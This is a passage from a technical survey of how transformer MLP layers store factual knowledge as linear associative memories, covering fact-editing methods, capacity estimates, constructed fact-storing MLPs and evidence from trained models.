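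Most later methods keep the projection and are meant to fix its problems. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes two such methods. EvoEdit lets the null space change as edits accumulate, and LOKI is designed to handle long sequences of edits without storing the earlier ones.

### Replacing the whole memory

Nobody has a full list of the facts stored in a trained language model, so it is hard to say how much of the damage could have been avoided. Garcia and colleagues got around this problem by editing the one-layer transformer whose MLP holds 16,384 book-author pairs. They gave 2%, 5% or 10% of the books a new author. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed the MLP's output matrix. A fourth method, MLP swapping, replaced the MLP with a new one trained on the complete revised list and left the rest of the transformer unchanged.

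The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the changed facts, on new wordings of them, and on the facts that should have stayed the same. For every method except swapping, Garcia and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best.

| Method | Score, 2% edited | Score, 5% edited | Score, 10% edited | Changed facts right, 10% | Other facts right, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
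| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 0.766 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.834 | 0.001 |

ROME's exact constraint stored most of the new authors but destroyed the rest of the memory, while MEMIT's penalty preserved the old facts but stored almost none of the new ones. We would expect both results from the methods' objectives. AlphaEdit came between them, although its projection had very little room: at 10% edited, there were 14,746 facts to protect and only 512 hidden activations.

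With 32 facts per dimension, the side-effect formula gives a typical shift of 4.3% of ‖r‖ per edit. If the shifts are independent, they add up to about 0.8‖r‖ after the 328 edits in the 2% condition. That is a large error for exact recall, but in a 256-dimensional output, a random error of that size would seldom make the wrong author the closest match. Yet after ROME's edits, the model got only 0.9% of the unchanged facts right. Either the keys overlap much more strongly and systematically than the average suggests, or the version of ROME that Garcia and colleagues adapted to this small model behaves worse than the original formula.

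A wider MLP was easier to edit. When Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with a constructed MLP of 1,024 hidden activations, the best of the three editing methods scored 0.847 at 10%, and swapping stayed above 0.98. The formula predicts that extra dimensions help, but the two MLPs also differed in how they were built.

Swapping trains the new MLP on the correct answer to every question in the test, an advantage that no editor of a pretrained model has. It is small-scale retraining and doesn't show how to edit a large model. But it does show that a matrix of the same size had room for the revised facts, so the editing methods failed because of how they wrote the facts, not because the memory was full.

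### What edit damage can reveal about training

The fraction h_ij/h_ii doesn't depend on W, so although a large overlap predicts that editing one subject will affect another, it doesn't show that the two subjects' facts interfered during training, or even that W stores those facts.

Because many facts recur during training, later updates can also repair earlier damage from overlaps, as later passes do under the step-by-step learning rule for linear memories. A sequence of edits lacks this repair, since an editor writes each new fact once and protects the others only through C.

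This difference limits what we can conclude from memories that fill up quickly. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, studied memories that add each new fact as an outer product while a model is in use. Recall collapsed after as few as 5 facts when the keys were very similar (mean cosine similarity above 0.6), and after about 20 to 75 facts when they were moderately similar. They state that this limit does not apply to facts that a model learns slowly in pretraining.

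The amount of damage is also a poor guide to how many facts a matrix holds, because the typical shift per edit is close to ‖r‖/√D for any N well above D. An edit may disturb other facts more than learning the same fact in training would have, because the value vectors ROME writes can be unusually long.

An experimenter would have to measure interference from training in an unedited model. They could compare subjects whose keys overlap strongly at a middle layer with subjects whose keys overlap little with any others, choosing groups that appear about equally often in the training text. If stored pairs interfere, the model should make more mistakes about the first group, and its wrong answers should tend to be the attributes of the overlapping subjects. The overlapping subjects would need names that don't look alike, since a model may also guess the same birthplace for two similar names without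 having stored either.

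## How many facts can a linear memory hold, and how many does an MLP hold?

If recall has to be exact, each output matrix in GPT-2 XL can hold at most 6,400 arbitrary pairs. A language model needs less precision to answer a question, because the right word only has to score higher than the others. The equivalent standard for a memory is argmax recall, which requires its output to score higher with the right value than with any other stored value. By this standard, the same matrix can hold many times more facts. The standard is an idealization for MLPs in the middle layers, because their output passes through further layers before the model scores any words.

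### Why large crosstalk can do little harm

The correlation matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ is the simplest case to work out. Suppose all keys and values are random vectors of length 1, with D entries in each key and H in each value. When the query is k_r, the score of the value v_i is

v_iᵀWk_r = v_iᵀv_r + Σ_{j≠r} (k_jᵀk_r)(v_iᵀv_j)

The right value, v_r, scores 1 on the first term. The sum is noise, and its size follows from three steps:

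1. Two random unit vectors with D entries typically have an inner product of about 1/√D. In GPT-2 XL's dimensions, two keys overlap by about 0.0125.
2. Two values overlap by about 1/√H, or 0.025.
3. Each term of the sum is the product of a key overlap and a value overlap, so it is about 1/√(DH) and has a random sign. N such terms add up to about √(N/(DH)).

In a square matrix, where keys and values both have H entries, the noise is √N/H.

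Argmax recall succeeds when the right value's score is higher than the N − 1 noisy scores of the wrong values. The highest of N random draws is roughly √(2 ln N) times their typical size, and this factor grows very slowly with N. Argmax recall therefore works as long as N log N stays below a fixed fraction of DH. With argmax recall, a square matrix can hold on the order of H²/log N facts, compared with H for exact recall.

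The next table applies the estimate to GPT-2 XL's output matrix. The scores include the small direct overlap between the wrong value and the right one.

| Stored pairs | Length of the crosstalk (right value: 1) | Typical size of a wrong value's score (right value: 1) | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 400,000 | 7.9 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
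| 760,000 | 10.9 | 0.27 | 1.32 |

With 100,000 pairs, the crosstalk is four times as long as the right value, so exact recall fails. But the crosstalk is spread over 1,600 dimensions, and only the part along a particular wrong value raises that value's score. This is also why Abdulla and colleagues' artificial memory nearly always picked the right value despite its large crosstalk.

Setting N ln N equal to DH and ignoring constants gives about 760,000 facts, over a hundred times the limit for exact recall. This is too many for a plain correlation matrix, because the highest wrong score would usually exceed the right one, as the last row of the table shows. For every query to return the right answer, N ln N has to stay below about DH/8, which allows about 110,000 facts, still 17 times the exact limit. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies the sharp asymptotics of this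 linear case.

### Facts that share an answer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a square matrix reaches this scale, up to extra logarithmic factors. Their matrix is the plain sum of outer products, and the keys and values are random unit vectors. The keys must overlap, since there are far more than H of them.

The proof also assumes that no two keys share a value. Nichani and colleagues note that without this assumption, the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as H. Real facts often violate it, since many people were born in France, for example. If S people share an answer, their key overlaps all multiply the same value vector, so the noise in that answer's score is about √(S/D), and adding value dimensions does not reduce it.

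Suppose GPT-2 XL's output matrix stored the countries of 100,000 people, with 1,000 people for each of 100 countries. Each wrong country's score would have noise of about 0.4, and the highest of the 99 wrong scores would typically be about 1, the same as the right country's score, so roughly half of the queries would fail. If each person had a different answer instead, the highest wrong score would be only 0.45.

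A trained network may avoid this problem. If earlier layers give the keys of all French people a shared component, one stored direction is enough for all of them.

Facts also differ in how often they come up. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2023), whose model *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates. The memory is again a square matrix of summed outer products with an argmax readout, but each product has a weight that depends on how the memory learns. The inputs follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common one appears with a probability proportional to i^(−β). After T training examples, the error on new queries is approximately

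T^(−(1−1/β)) + H^(−c)

The first term is the error from limited data. After T examples, roughly the T^(1/β) most common inputs have appeared, and the first term is the combined probability of the rest. The second term is the error from limited capacity, which more data doesn't reduce. The exponent c depends on the weights.

The effect of the capacity limit depends strongly on β. A memory that held only the 1,600 most common inputs and failed on all others would fail on about 0.04% of queries with β = 2, but on about 45% with β = 1.1. A memory can therefore have a low error rate on typical questions while storing only a small fraction of the facts.

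### What the nonlinear first layer adds

The estimate for GPT-2 XL treated the keys as random vectors in 6,400 dimensions. That assumption needs justification, because an MLP computes the keys from an input with only 1,600 entries. If the function σ were linear, the MLP would reduce to a single 1,600 × 1,600 matrix, and N log N would be limited by H² instead of DH. Ignoring constants, the MLP could then hold about 210,000 facts instead of 760,000, however many hidden activations it had.

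Two random inputs have an inner product, or overlap, of about 1/√H (0.025). A random linear first layer roughly preserves this overlap, so widening the layer doesn't separate the keys. A nonlinear layer can shrink the overlap. In the construction that Garcia and colleagues analyse, each hidden activation is the product of two random projections of the input. The overlap between two keys is on average the square of the inputs' overlap, about 0.0006, plus random error of about 1/√D (0.0125). The random error dominates, so the keys overlap about as much as random vectors with D entries.

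The noise in a score is then √(N/(DH)), as before, and N log N can grow in proportion to DH. This growth stops at D of about H², where the random error has fallen to the level of the squared overlap. GPT-2 XL would need 2.56 million hidden activations per layer to reach that point, 400 times as many as it has.

Nichani and colleagues proved a capacity of this order for a two-layer MLP. They draw the first matrix at random and choose the second so that the MLP approximately adds up the stored values, each weighted by a power of the overlap between the query and its stored input. Higher powers suppress small overlaps more strongly, and wider MLPs can use higher powers, so they can store more facts.

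Experiments with trained memories also tested the prediction. The task was to map each of N inputs to its own answer, and the experiments measured the largest N at which accuracy was at least 99%. H² had to grow in proportion to N log N for linear memories, as did the product DH for MLPs.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build an MLP memory in which the vectors for all subjects, relations and answers are orthogonal to each other, which makes the analysis easier. The MLP uses three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations there are 10,000 facts, but with 1,000 possible answers the MLP needs three million neurons. If the vectors overlapped, the total number of parameters could be nearly proportional to the number of facts. Unlike a one-way memory, the larger MLP can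 return any part of a subject-relation-answer triple, including the subject, when given the other two.

### How close the constructions come to the limit

Counting gives a limit that applies to every design. An MLP with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. If each of N subjects can have any of M answers, there are M^N possible lists of facts, and each list needs its own setting. Therefore

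bP ≥ N log₂ M

This limit assumes fixed precision. Nichani and colleagues point out that some networks memorize N labels with only about √N parameters, but each parameter then needs about √N bits. Counting only parameters would greatly overstate these networks' efficiency.

The table compares the number of parameters that different designs need for N facts with up to N different answers, leaving out constant factors.

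| Design | Parameters | Conditions on keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Counting limit | N log N | none |
| Exact output of every value | HN | keys in general position |
| Nichani and colleagues | N log¹² N | random unit vectors |
| Encoder and decoder | N log N / ρ² | keys in general position, ρ above zero |
| Random features with a correlation matrix | N log N | random unit vectors |

For a million facts, the eleven extra logarithms in the power of 12 multiply the parameter count by more than 10¹², so the proof guarantees nothing for an MLP of realistic size. In experiments, the constructed MLPs do much better than the proof guarantees.

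The encoder-decoder design comes from Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. Exact recall is expensive because every fact needs H output numbers. Their MLP instead gives each answer a short code:

1. For each answer, find the output direction that best separates it from all the others.
2. Compress these directions into codes with a random matrix. The codes can be short, with a length proportional to log N, because random projections approximately preserve inner products.
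3. Choose the first layer and part of the output matrix so that the MLP computes the right code exactly for every key.
4. Multiply the code by the random matrix to get an output with H entries.

The best output direction is not always the answer's own vector. For example, if the vectors for two answers are (1, 0) and (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the second answer wins even though the output matches the first exactly. An output of (−1, 0) gives scores of −1 and −2, and the first answer wins. So exact recall is sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient for argmax recall. This fits Meng and colleagues' practice of searching for any value vector that makes the later layers produce the desired answer.

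Dugan and colleagues define decodability, ρ, to measure how well the best possible outputs separate the answers. It is the smallest lead that any answer's score has over its closest competitor's, divided by the distance between the two answer vectors. For nearly orthogonal unit vectors, ρ is about 0.7. If crowding lowers it to 0.07, the codes have to be a hundred times longer. In their experiments, ρ explained over 97% of the variation in the size of MLP needed to store a fixed number of facts. This held for both constructed MLPs and those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that answers with crowded vectors are hard for any efficient memory to store.

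### The decoding margin

A memory that ranks every right answer first can still be of little use inside a transformer, because the queries attention produces always contain some noise. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the decoding margin, the score of the right value minus the score of a competitor. A memory has stored a list of facts if its smallest margin over all facts and competitors is positive. How much error in the query it tolerates depends on the size of that margin.

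They tested this with 2,048 facts and MLPs of 16 to 256 hidden activations. They trained an attention layer to find a key among irrelevant tokens, then froze it and inserted separately trained MLPs. On their own, the MLPs answered every query correctly once the smallest margin was positive. The combined network was less accurate until that margin was clearly above zero. In a separate experiment, the error that attention added to the query grew with the number of irrelevant tokens.

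For random unit keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that with high probability the smallest margin is at least

1 − c√(N log N / (DH))

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. The 1 is the signal and the square root is the crosstalk. The rough estimate for the correlation matrix corresponds to a c of about 2.8. If the network needs a margin of 0.5 instead of one just above zero, the crosstalk has to be half as large, so N log N can be only a quarter as large. The bound requires D to be at most about H²/log N. They also prove that no memory with D hidden features can do much better, apart from logarithmic factors.

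The MLP behind this bound is built directly on Kohonen's memory. Its first layer is random, and its output matrix is the sum of the outer products of each value with its key's hidden activations. This matrix is constructed from key-value pairs given in advance, whereas any existing MLP can be rewritten as a whitened memory of its own outputs.

Keys and values in real models are not random. For the general case, Garcia and colleagues multiply the number of parameters by

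(P_key · P_val · P_align / S)²

- P_key grows when the stored keys overlap more than random ones.
- P_val grows when the values do.
- P_align grows when the facts whose keys resemble the query are also the ones whose values are easiest to confuse with the right answer.
- S measures the strength of the signal and falls if some values are too close together.

Doubling any one of the three penalties quadruples the cost. P_align is a serious concern for factual knowledge because similar subjects often have similar attributes. For example, two towers in neighbouring cities may have similar keys and similar values.

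In tests with 128 facts, they pulled the keys, the values or both towards a common direction, and the predicted margin explained at least 95% of the variation in the measured one. They then used activations from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and again found that the number of parameters grew in proportion to N log N. In that test, a "fact" was the MLP's input and output at a randomly chosen token of Wikipedia text. The result shows that the construction can handle the geometry of real activations, but it isn't evidence about which facts the model itself stored or how.

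### The gap to trained MLPs

Trained MLPs follow the same scaling as the constructions but need fewer parameters. The best closed-form construction of Garcia and colleagues needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, or 4 to 8 times as many when the keys and values were strongly skewed. This construction adapts the first layer to the stored keys and values by solving two least-squares problems, then whitens the hidden activations. The comparison covers H between 64 and 128 and up to 16,384 facts. The MLPs were trained by gradient descent for up to 10,000 passes over the facts, and success meant getting every fact right.

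Inside a one-layer transformer, the gap narrowed to a factor of 3 or less, possibly because the transformer requires a margin, and a trained MLP also needs extra parameters to provide one.

Dugan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 for their encoder-decoder design. The gap fell to about 4 when they kept the two-part structure but trained both parts by gradient descent. The hand-built weights, rather than the short code, therefore caused much of the inefficiency. They also found a tradeoff between capacity and usability. Whitening the values made their constructed MLPs up to 32 times more efficient when ρ was low, but it made the outputs more sensitive to small changes in the query, and a transformer then used these MLPs less reliably.

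### Bits per parameter in language models

Estimates for whole language models measure capacity in bits rather than facts. Choosing one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits, so a fact whose answer is one of 100 countries takes 6.6 bits, and a fact with 760,000 possible answers takes 19.5.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial triples and concluded that language models can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is stored in only 8 bits. They count knowledge that the model can use in later tasks. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or about 2.1 billion facts with 100 possible answers each. By their estimate, that is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

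In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues separate unintended memorization from generalization, and they found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. Their figure and Allen-Zhu and Li's can both be right, because Morris and colleagues measure information about the training data, which would include a memorized string of random text, while Allen-Zhu and Li measure facts that the model can retrieve.

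Practical estimates of capacity vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that memorizing all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The length of training affects how much a model stores, so any estimate of capacity is for a particular training procedure.

If GPT-2 XL's output matrix were a correlation matrix holding 110,000 facts, few enough for every query to be answered correctly, it would store 0.18 bits per entry. With 760,000 facts it would store 1.44 bits per entry, but many answers would be wrong. Counting the first layer's entries too would halve both figures. Willshaw calculated a maximum of about 0.69 bits per switch for the associative net.

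At 2 bits per parameter, all of GPT-2 XL could hold about 150 million facts of 19.5 bits each. Its 48 output matrices could hold about 36 million, even at the optimistic figure of 760,000 facts per matrix. If the 2-bit figure applies to this model, either the other weights also store facts or training stores facts in the output matrices more efficiently than a correlation matrix would.

### What a match in scaling shows

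The constructions show that an MLP can store facts at close to the best possible rate with an output matrix of the kind Kohonen described. Storage that grows in proportion to the number of parameters is evidence against two less efficient designs. If each fact had its own neuron, a layer of GPT-2 XL could hold only 6,400 facts. If the layer had to output every value exactly, it would need about 1,600 parameters per fact.

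The match doesn't show that training produces such a memory, because different mechanisms have the same scaling. A random first layer with a correlation matrix has this scaling, and so does an encoder-decoder MLP that computes short codes. Their output matrices would differ in rank. A correlation matrix built from many random pairs uses all 1,600 output dimensions, while the encoder-decoder's output matrix has rank at most the length of its codes.

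Attention can also store facts at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer without an MLP can answer every question in an artificial recall task if it has enough attention weights. In a transformer with both parts, more weights in one can make up for fewer in the other. Garcia and colleagues found that transformers stored 2 to 8 times as many facts when tested on the facts used in training as when they swapped in an MLP with a new list of facts before testing. They suggest that the attention weights had learned some of the facts. The number of facts a whole model holds is therefore a poor guide to how many its MLPs hold.

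There is some evidence that training can find a linear memory in simple settings. The first step of least-squares training from an all-zero matrix gives a correlation matrix, and Nichani and colleagues show the same for an objective that rewards the inner product between the output and the correct value. But language models train on a different objective over many steps.

Huang and colleagues offer indirect support. They fine-tuned a small transformer to infer a relation from two examples and apply it to a new subject, using their constructed memory as the MLP. The attention layer developed a pattern similar to the one that appeared when they used an MLP that had learned the facts in pretraining. This similarity doesn't show that the two MLPs work the same way internally.

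Trained MLPs store the same facts with a sixth to a tenth of the parameters of the best closed-form construction, which is evidence that they may not store facts as linear associative memories do. Gradient descent uses the weights more efficiently than a correlation matrix does, even after whitening and an adapted first layer. It could be refining the same kind of memory, for instance by choosing keys that overlap less, or using a mechanism that none of the constructions contains.

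## Where do trained MLPs depart from a linear memory?

The linear-memory model describes one matrix, W, in one layer. A language model's answer about the Space Needle also depends on the MLP's first layer, dozens of other transformer layers, attention, and a relation that the prompt may not name until after the subject. The training objective also contains no target vectors for W. These are all reasons to doubt the linear-memory model, though most have a reasonable reply.

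### Names need a nonlinear first layer

W acts linearly on the hidden activations k, but k is a nonlinear function of the MLP's input x. To see what the nonlinearity contributes, suppose x is just the sum of the vectors for a first name and a surname, and take four invented athletes:

| | Reed | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | basketball | tennis |
| Beth | tennis | basketball |

Suppose Anna Reed and Beth Cole play basketball, while Anna Cole and Beth Reed play tennis. Under any linear map from x to the sport, basketball's lead over tennis is the sum of a contribution from the first name and one from the surname. The lead must be positive for Anna Reed and Beth Cole, so the four contributions must sum to a positive number. It must be negative for Anna Cole and Beth Reed, so the same four contributions must sum to a negative number. No linear map can therefore get all four athletes right. A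 hidden neuron solves the problem by adding up the evidence for "Anna" and "Reed" and subtracting a threshold, so that it is active only if both are present. W can then map that neuron to basketball.

The linear-memory model allows for this because its key is k, not x. But a large part of looking up a person is combining the parts of their name into a distinctive pattern. This happens before W, and the model takes the resulting pattern as given.

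In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out such a lookup neuron by neuron for a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They extracted a stack of five MLP layers from a pretrained language model. The stack takes the sum of the vectors for the tokens in a name and produces a vector from which a linear readout gives the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset. So the MLPs do perform a lookup here, and its result has the form that the linear-memory model predicts for values.

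Explaining how the neurons carry out the lookup was harder. The team ruled out some simple hypotheses but thought it had mostly failed to explain the mechanism fully. If each fact is spread over thousands of activations, we would expect a neuron-level search to fail, so the result fits whole-vector keys better than one memory per neuron. This is weak evidence, though, because the search could also fail for any other mechanism that is hard to see in single neurons. The five layers are also a problem for the simplest version of the model, in which one matrix holds the fact.

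### Linear stand-ins for whole MLPs

If the MLP's first layer mattered little, a single matrix could replace the whole MLP, and Kohonen's memory would describe all of it, with the hidden state as the key. Balogh (2026) tested this on six pretrained models in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. For each transformer layer, he collected the MLP's inputs and outputs at 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and used ridge regression to fit a linear map from inputs to outputs. This map is a least-squares memory with a small correction for noise, with the MLP's inputs as keys and its outputs as values. He then replaced the MLP with the map and measured how much perplexity rose on other text.

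| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

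The GPT-2 MLPs are surprisingly easy to replace. The exception is layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium, where Balogh calls the effect of replacement catastrophic and leaves the layer out of the sweep. In the Pythia models, the effect depends heavily on the layer. Replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 in Pythia-2.8B reduces performance by less than 4%, and these layers are at about the depth where causal tracing places factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Large, the layer that can be replaced with the least damage comes much earlier.

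A small rise in perplexity when a linear map replaces an MLP could mean that the MLP is nearly linear or that the model barely needs it. Balogh points out that a layer can be nearly linear even if its MLP is highly nonlinear, as long as the MLP adds little to the hidden state. The second explanation is a serious possibility because restoring a single MLP's output in causal tracing did almost nothing. Comparing the effect of the linear replacement with the effect of deleting the MLP would help distinguish the two explanations.

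Replacing several MLPs with linear maps at once raises perplexity much more than replacing one. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a single middle layer raised it by at most 2.5%, but replacing layers 10 to 13 together raised it by 17.9%, and replacing twelve layers raised it by 246%. Further training repaired much of the damage, and after long fine-tuning a model with four linear layers was 13.5% better than the original. The unaltered model improved by 14.8% with the same fine-tuning, so the linear layers alone brought no advantage, although Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers had been harmful. Only a version that could switch between the linear map and the MLP did better, improving by 17.3%.

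The averages also hide a small number of tokens where the nonlinearity matters a great deal. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the linear map raised the loss by a median of only 0.003, but at one token in twenty it raised the loss by 0.45 or more, enough to cut the probability of the correct next word by over a third. Tokens where a text states a fact about a rare name could easily be among these. Perplexity on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about whether a linear MLP can still recall facts, and the obvious next experiment is to test the altered model on CounterFact.

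Balogh also checked whether particular words need the nonlinear computation. At layer 12, he listed 221 tokens for which the linear map made predictions worse on average. Of these, 149 reappeared in other Wikipedia articles, and the linear map still made predictions worse for only 47. The need for nonlinearity evidently depends more on context than on the word. The test covers only tokens that occur at least ten times in the sample, which excludes most names.

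Studies often report how much of the output variance a linear map explains. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that measure. In GPT-2, eight of 768 directions contain 95% of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The model's predictions evidently depend heavily on the low-variance directions, which is also why whitening makes such a difference to ROME's edits.

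The same paper fitted linear maps to whole transformer blocks, so its results cover attention as well as the MLP. The maps explained about 95% of the variance in every GPT-2 block. In Mistral 7B they explained 17% in the first block, 58% in block 15 and 93% in the last. Replacing Mistral's last block with its linear map added 1.71 to perplexity, but replacing five blocks in sequence added 151. Each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks, so the maps fitted to those blocks no longer suited them. GPT-2's near-linearity may therefore not carry over to newer models, and even in GPT-2 it holds only while the rest of the network is unchanged.

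*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best approximates an MLP when its inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of them. Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a classifier with one hidden layer, trained on images of handwritten digits. The linear approximation got sharply worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one stayed about equally good and still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. The linear part still mattered, since removing the ten input directions it used, out of 784, reduced the classifier to near-random guessing.

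If transformer MLPs were also close to quadratic, their keys would amount to products of pairs of input features, such as a first name and a surname. The memories that Garcia and colleagues constructed work this way. But Belrose and Rigg's result is not direct evidence about factual recall, because it comes from a network that recognizes digits, which has no facts about individuals to store, and they leave transformers to future work.

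### Recall adds up over many layers

The original linear-memory model stores a fact in the output matrix of one layer. Trained models seem to build an answer across many layers. According to Geva and colleagues, MLPs in many layers add attributes to the subject's hidden state, and attention in later layers extracts the one that answers the prompt.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent, qualitatively different mechanisms whose contributions to the correct answer add up. For example, one mechanism might raise the scores of all countries, and another the scores of everything connected with the Colosseum. Italy would then score highest because both mechanisms raise its score, although neither could have produced the answer alone.

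This is bad news for the claim that one layer holds the fact, but it does little harm to the linear algebra. The contributions of L layers to the hidden state add up, and their sum is again the output of a single linear memory:

W₁k₁ + W₂k₂ + … + W_L k_L = [W₁ W₂ … W_L] (k₁, k₂, …, k_L)

The summed output of several MLP layers equals the output of one larger linear memory, whose matrix joins the layers' output matrices side by side and whose key joins their activation vectors. For ten layers of GPT-2 XL, the joined matrix has 1,600 rows and 64,000 columns, so it could recall 64,000 arbitrary pairs exactly, ten times as many as one layer. If the crosstalk in the layers is independent, it partly cancels in the sum, while every layer adds to the correct answer. A fact too weak to recover from any single matrix could still be recoverable from the sum.

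The joined memory is linear only if the keys are fixed, but higher layers compute their keys partly from the output of lower layers. Changing a pair in layer 15 therefore also changes the queries that reach layer 20. Because of this dependence, an editor can't treat the layers as one large matrix, and a theory of how training fills them has to account for it.

### How much of the memory is in attention?

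In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the first attention layers at the subject's last token matter more than they do in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues reported this in a 2022 appendix and suggested that attention might play a larger role in storing facts in these models. If so, the linear memory in the MLPs would be only part of how they store facts.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, gives a different explanation for GPT-J: the early attention layers probably recognize the subject's name and assemble it from its tokens. In its experiments, holding attention's outputs at the subject's last token to their corrupted values did not change how much restoring a hidden state helped recall, but doing the same to the MLPs made a large difference.

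The design of GPT-J supports this reply, because its layer 0 MLP receives only the token's own vector. Before any MLP can compute a key for "Space Needle", attention in an earlier layer has to bring "Space" to "Needle". Early attention would then be necessary for recall without storing the fact. But assembling a name and storing facts about it are hard to tell apart in a trace, because disrupting either one makes the answer disappear. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) found that the average traces of GPT-J and Llama 2 (7B) resemble GPT-2 XL's. Choe and colleagues' experiments on Qwen models gave conflicting results about attention.

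The attention heads that link subjects to attributes in their own weights are a stronger objection because they evidently do store facts, but they need not store them differently. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses a two-layer transformer and writes its attention matrices, too, as sums of outer products. The analysis assumes nearly orthogonal embeddings, which real models don't have. It shows that finding facts in attention contradicts the claim about where facts are stored, but leaves open whether the storage is a linear associative memory.

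### One value for many questions

When the relation comes after the subject, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown", W returns the same value at "Needle" for every question about the tower. A memory that stores a separate answer for each pair of subject and relation can't work at this position, because the one value has to contain all the tower's attributes.

A linear memory can store several attributes of a subject by adding their vectors together. Suppose W is a correlation matrix and each of N subjects has a value that is the sum of R random unit vectors, one per attribute. Each stored value is then about √R times longer, so the crosstalk in any score grows from √(N/(DH)) to √(NR/(DH)) and depends on the total number of facts, NR. In GPT-2 XL's dimensions, 10,000 subjects with ten attributes each produce crosstalk of about 0.10, as much as 100,000 subjects with one attribute each. The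 subject's own attributes also overlap a little with wrong answers, which adds noise of about 0.08. Adding attributes together is therefore only slightly noisier than storing the same number of facts under separate subjects, but all ten attributes score about 1, and something else has to select the one that the question asks for.

An attention head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it copies, so it could make this selection if each kind of attribute had its own linear readout. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) tested for such readouts. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), Hernandez and colleagues used a few examples per relation to estimate a linear map (plus a constant) from the subject's hidden state to the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer.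 They reported no linear encoding of the output vectors that the model uses to score the answer words.

Ravfogel and colleagues did find such an encoding, using more facts per relation and a different training objective. For each relation they trained a linear map from the hidden state at the subject's last token to the output vector of the answer's first token. They then tested the map on subjects that it had not seen in training. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct token in the whole vocabulary, so it is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. They averaged the scores in the best layers over five models, including Llama 3.1 (8B) and Phi-4:

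| Kind of subject | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

A repeat of the test used human-curated facts from Wikipedia, limited to those the model knew. In three models, the linear readout ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This is good evidence that hidden states carry attributes in the bundled form that the linear-memory model needs.

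The scores don't show that W wrote those attributes. For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input, before any MLP had run, probably because names hint at nationality and language. It rose through the middle layers and peaked at 50% to 80% of the model's depth. We would expect this rise if the MLPs add attributes, but attention also contributes to the same hidden states.

The relation can also contribute to the answer independently of the subject. *Relation Also Knows* converts hidden states of GPT-2 XL into rankings of words. For the prompt "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top ten words in layer 35 include English, Arabic, Hindi and Italian, which are plausible answers to any question about a native language. Two or three such samples are weak evidence, but they fit Chughtai and colleagues' finding that an answer is a sum of separate contributions. They also explain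 how a model can give a sensible answer about someone for whom it has stored nothing.

### Facts stored in the arrangement of the vectors

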